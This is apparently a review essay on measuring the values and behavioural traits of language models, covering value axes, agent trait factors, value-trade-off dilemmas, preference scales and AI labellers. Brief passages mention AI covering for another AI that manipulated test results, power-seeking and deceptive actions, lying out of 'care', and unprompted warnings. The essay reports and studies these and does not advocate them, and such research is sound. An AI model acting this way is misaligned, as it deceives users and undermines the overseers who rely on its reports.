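| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor vs. execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation |

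Together the axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values. If the 339 labels were unrelated and varied equally, any four dimensions would capture only about 1.2 per cent, so the values do vary together to some extent. But four scores are still a very incomplete description of the values in a reply.

The differences between models are smaller still. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and towards depth by 0.23. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 and towards warmth by 0.17, and Opus 4.6 leaned towards rigor by 0.10. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation will be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the models were identical.

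The first axis doesn't fit Schwartz's circle well. Deference resembles conformity and caution resembles security, which are neighbours on the circle, but in Claude's replies deference and caution fall at opposite ends of the axis. This makes sense for an assistant, because users sometimes want things that could hurt them. The labels match Schwartz's values only loosely, but the axis suggests that an assistant's job can create its own conflicts between values.

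### How agents go about their work

Anthropic compared three models from one company, while Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 80 models from many developers in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 public records of agents doing tasks such as programming, research and customer service, and analysed a balanced sample of 27,803.

The researchers described each record with 318 features. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled every step with behaviours such as planning, reasoning or executing a command. These labels gave 211 features, including how often planning follows reasoning. The other 107 came from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and positive emotion.

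A model that often works on programming tasks will use different words from one that books flights. To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues modelled each feature as

feature = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and subtracted the task and harness effects. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Each feature then had to pass three filters.

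| Filter | What it requires | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two random halves of a model's records on one task give similar averages | Reliability of 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency | Models that score high on one task also score high on others | Average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| Discriminability | Enough of the remaining variation lies between models | 10 per cent | 79 |

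Anthropic's deference vs. caution axis would fail the last filter, because differences between the three Claude models account for only about 3 to 4 per cent of the variation on it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since 80 models from different developers can differ more than three from the same developer.

Factor analysis of the 79 surviving features gave two factors for behaviour and four for language.

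| Factor | What a high scorer does | A high-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Energetic | Narrates its checking, with phrases such as "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp |
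| Absolutist | Uses words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro |

The factors mostly stay the same when the set of tasks changes. When the researchers left out each of the 12 task types in turn and repeated the analysis, the two behaviour factors reappeared each time with congruence coefficients of at least 0.97. The absolutist factor was the least stable, and its coefficient fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks.

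However, part of this structure follows from how the features overlap. Twenty of the 31 surviving behaviour features involve planning or reasoning. Suppose one model plans in 60 per cent of its steps and another in 20 per cent, regardless of the previous step. Planning will then follow reasoning, evaluation or a decision 60 per cent of the time in the first model and 20 per cent in the second. All these features will correlate across models even though only the amount of planning differs. The two factors may therefore reflect little more than some models stating more plans and others writing out more analysis.

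The six factors hardly correlate with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The average absolute correlation was 0.11. The published significance levels imply a sample of about 65 models, and in a sample that size, unrelated measures would average about 0.10. The energetic factor correlated with extraversion at 0.07, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.31. The responsible factor correlated with agreeableness at −0.20, although a positive correlation would be expected.

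This agrees with Contreras's finding that models' self-descriptions barely match what observers see, even when the questions suit language models. But some of the pairs were poor matches. For example, saying "let me check" before opening a file has little to do with enjoying company. The questionnaires may also have mainly measured how models use the answer scale.

### What models choose in dilemmas

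A model's choice between two actions is better evidence of its motivations than its choice of words. Anthropic used the 3,307 values again to write scenarios in which a model had to trade one value off against another, and measured how much twelve leading models disagreed.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a test built on the same principle. Its sixteen values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, come mainly from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. The categories are therefore preset, though not by psychologists. In one of the test's 3,000 dilemmas, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients.

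Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and identified the values behind each action. When a model chooses an action, its values win against those behind the other action. Chiu and colleagues turned the wins into Elo ratings, which chess players use. In the standard Elo formula, a value rated *d* points above another should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

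Privacy ranked first or second for every developer's flagship model, while creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more, both ranked privacy fourteenth, although it ranked first in their choices. Across all sixteen values, the correlation between stated rankings and rankings based on choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With so few values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, and neither supports using a model's stated ranking to predict its choices.

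The researchers then tested whether values predict risky behaviour. Within the dilemmas, they compared how common a risk was among actions with and without a given value:

relative risk = P(risk | value behind the action) / P(risk | value not behind the action)

Power-seeking was 2.89 times as likely in actions labelled with creativity, and 0.22 times as likely in actions labelled with truthfulness. These figures are partly circular because Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the value labels and the risk labels, and it will rarely label the same action both truthful and deceptive.

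A separate benchmark, HarmBench, is a better test because it measures whether models help with misuse such as cybercrime, which the dilemmas don't cover. Across 28 models, six of the sixteen values correlated significantly with the HarmBench score, when about one would be expected by chance. Models that gave more weight to privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40) tended to be safer, while those that gave more weight to sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48) tended to be less safe.

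The result for care shows that a value's name is a poor guide to its effects, since caring about somebody in the dilemmas often meant lying to them or breaching their privacy. But the six correlations may not reflect six separate values. Elo ratings are relative, so a rise in one lowers others, and models with stricter safety training may simply put rules about privacy and honesty above all else.

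Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did without value categories altogether. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model values each outcome. In their model, the value of an outcome *x* has an average μ<sub>x</sub> and some random variation σ<sub>x</sub>, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

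where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1.0 and 0.5 and a variation of 0.5 for each, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. One scale can describe a model only if its choices are coherent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of values will fit. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models make more coherent choices.

Chiu and colleagues classify these as stated preferences, because the model only answers questions about outcomes. The format can also create preferences. For example, GPT-4o stopped favouring some nationalities once it could answer "no preference".

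Researchers can't infer from coherent choices alone which value categories, if any, produced them. They can find that a model ranks a cure for a disease above a sum of money on a single scale without learning whether it cares about health, fairness or public approval. But they could use such rankings to check whether the value conflicts described in Schwartz's theory appear in models' choices.

### Do the dimensions agree?

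| Study | What researchers observed | Who or what labelled it | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biedma and colleagues | Models' lists of their own values | GPT-4, with word-matching rules | Competence, character, integrity |
| *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* | Advice, mostly under value prompts | Language models specialised in values | Social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence, rationality |
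| Anthropic | Conversations with users | Claude | Deference vs. caution, warmth vs. rigor, depth vs. brevity, candor vs. execution |
| Zhao and colleagues | Agents' work records | GPT-OSS-120B and a word counter | Planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic, absolutist |
| Chiu and colleagues | Choices in dilemmas | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A ranking of sixteen preset values |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between outcomes | No value labels | One scale of preference |

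Concern for people appears in several rows as character, social responsibility or warmth, and in the spillover experiments as kindness. Caution appears as rule-following, as one end of Anthropic's first axis, and as Contreras's guardedness dimension.

However, dimensions with similar names can relate to each other differently. Warmth is the opposite of rigor in Claude's conversations, but social responsibility and rationality correlate positively in the five-factor system. If both pairs measured the same two things, at least one study would be wrong about the direction of the relation between them.

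Comparing the same model's scores across different studies is a stronger test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 appear in both Anthropic's data and the agent records. Sonnet 4.6 is the warmest of the three in conversation, but as an agent it scores lowest on the responsible factor, which measures polite and inclusive wording (−1.30, against −1.23 for Opus 4.7 and −0.68 for Opus 4.6). This small comparison gives no sign that warmth is one trait that appears in both settings. However, three models are too few to settle the question, and people may want encouragement from a chatbot that they don't want from a programming agent.

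### Motive or style?

Zhao and colleagues' filters establish that a feature is consistent across tasks, which a motivation should be. But a person's accent is also the same at work and at home, and doesn't explain any of their decisions. The four language factors are much like accents, since a model can write "we" and "please" while it deletes the wrong files.

Newer models also score lower on the responsible factor, which correlates with release date at −0.68. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because training for agent work rewards terse reports over the conversational style of older models.

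Planfulness seems less likely to be only a matter of style, because it concerns how a model organises its work and correlates with success at 0.38. But the score is based on the plans a model writes down, and the model may not follow them. Almost every OpenAI model scores low, which may be partly because some planning happens in the full reasoning that OpenAI hides for its proprietary models. Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning is visible, also scores −1.71.

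Anthropic's axes capture some behaviour that matters to users, but they may not all reflect stable values. Opus 4.7's tendency to give unprompted warnings, for example, changes what users learn and may change what they do. But Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, even after the adjustment for task and topic. If one stable concern for accuracy produced the rigor, it should vary less between languages. Claude also often repeats users' values back to them. In Huang and colleagues' data, it did so in about a fifth of the conversations where it supported them.

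The dilemmas come closest to measuring motives. The models' priorities in them hardly changed when the models could reason for longer, and stayed fairly consistent across contexts such as healthcare and education. Chiu and colleagues call these priorities revealed preferences, a term economists use for what people's purchases show about their wants. The models, however, only said what they would do in invented situations. The link to HarmBench is encouraging because HarmBench is separate from the dilemmas, but nobody has yet changed one of the sixteen priorities and checked whether a model's behaviour changes with it.

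### What an AI labeller can add

Labellers can introduce correlations that are absent from the model's behaviour. Suppose warmth and encouragement each appear independently in 30 per cent of conversations. The labeller assumes that warm people are encouraging, so it marks encouragement in half of the warm conversations that lack it. The two labels will then correlate at about 0.33, and a researcher may report a dimension of warmth that comes only from the labeller's assumption.

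Human checks offer limited reassurance that the models' labels are accurate. In Huang and colleagues' study, reviewers accepted 98.8 per cent of the values Claude had extracted, but accepting a plausible suggestion is easier than arriving at the same label independently. Zhao and colleagues compared labels that one person and GPT-OSS-120B assigned independently to 56 steps. The two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11.

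A kappa of 0.30 doesn't rule out accurate averages for each model, because random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of steps. But mistakes that depend on wording still skew those averages. If the labeller counts "let me look at the file" as a plan, models that narrate their work will seem to plan more.

AI labellers can also reintroduce human categories, because they learned words such as "warmth" and "integrity" from human writing. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's replies, and helpfulness was the most common value they found. The word counts in the agent study don't need an AI labeller, but they use categories that psychologists designed for people. These counts produced the factors that look least like human values and most like style.

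Researchers could find out how much of Anthropic's structure comes from the labeller by having some people and models from several developers label the same conversations independently. If deference still opposed caution in every labeller's results, there would be good reason to think that conflict describes Claude, whether or not it appears on Schwartz's circle.
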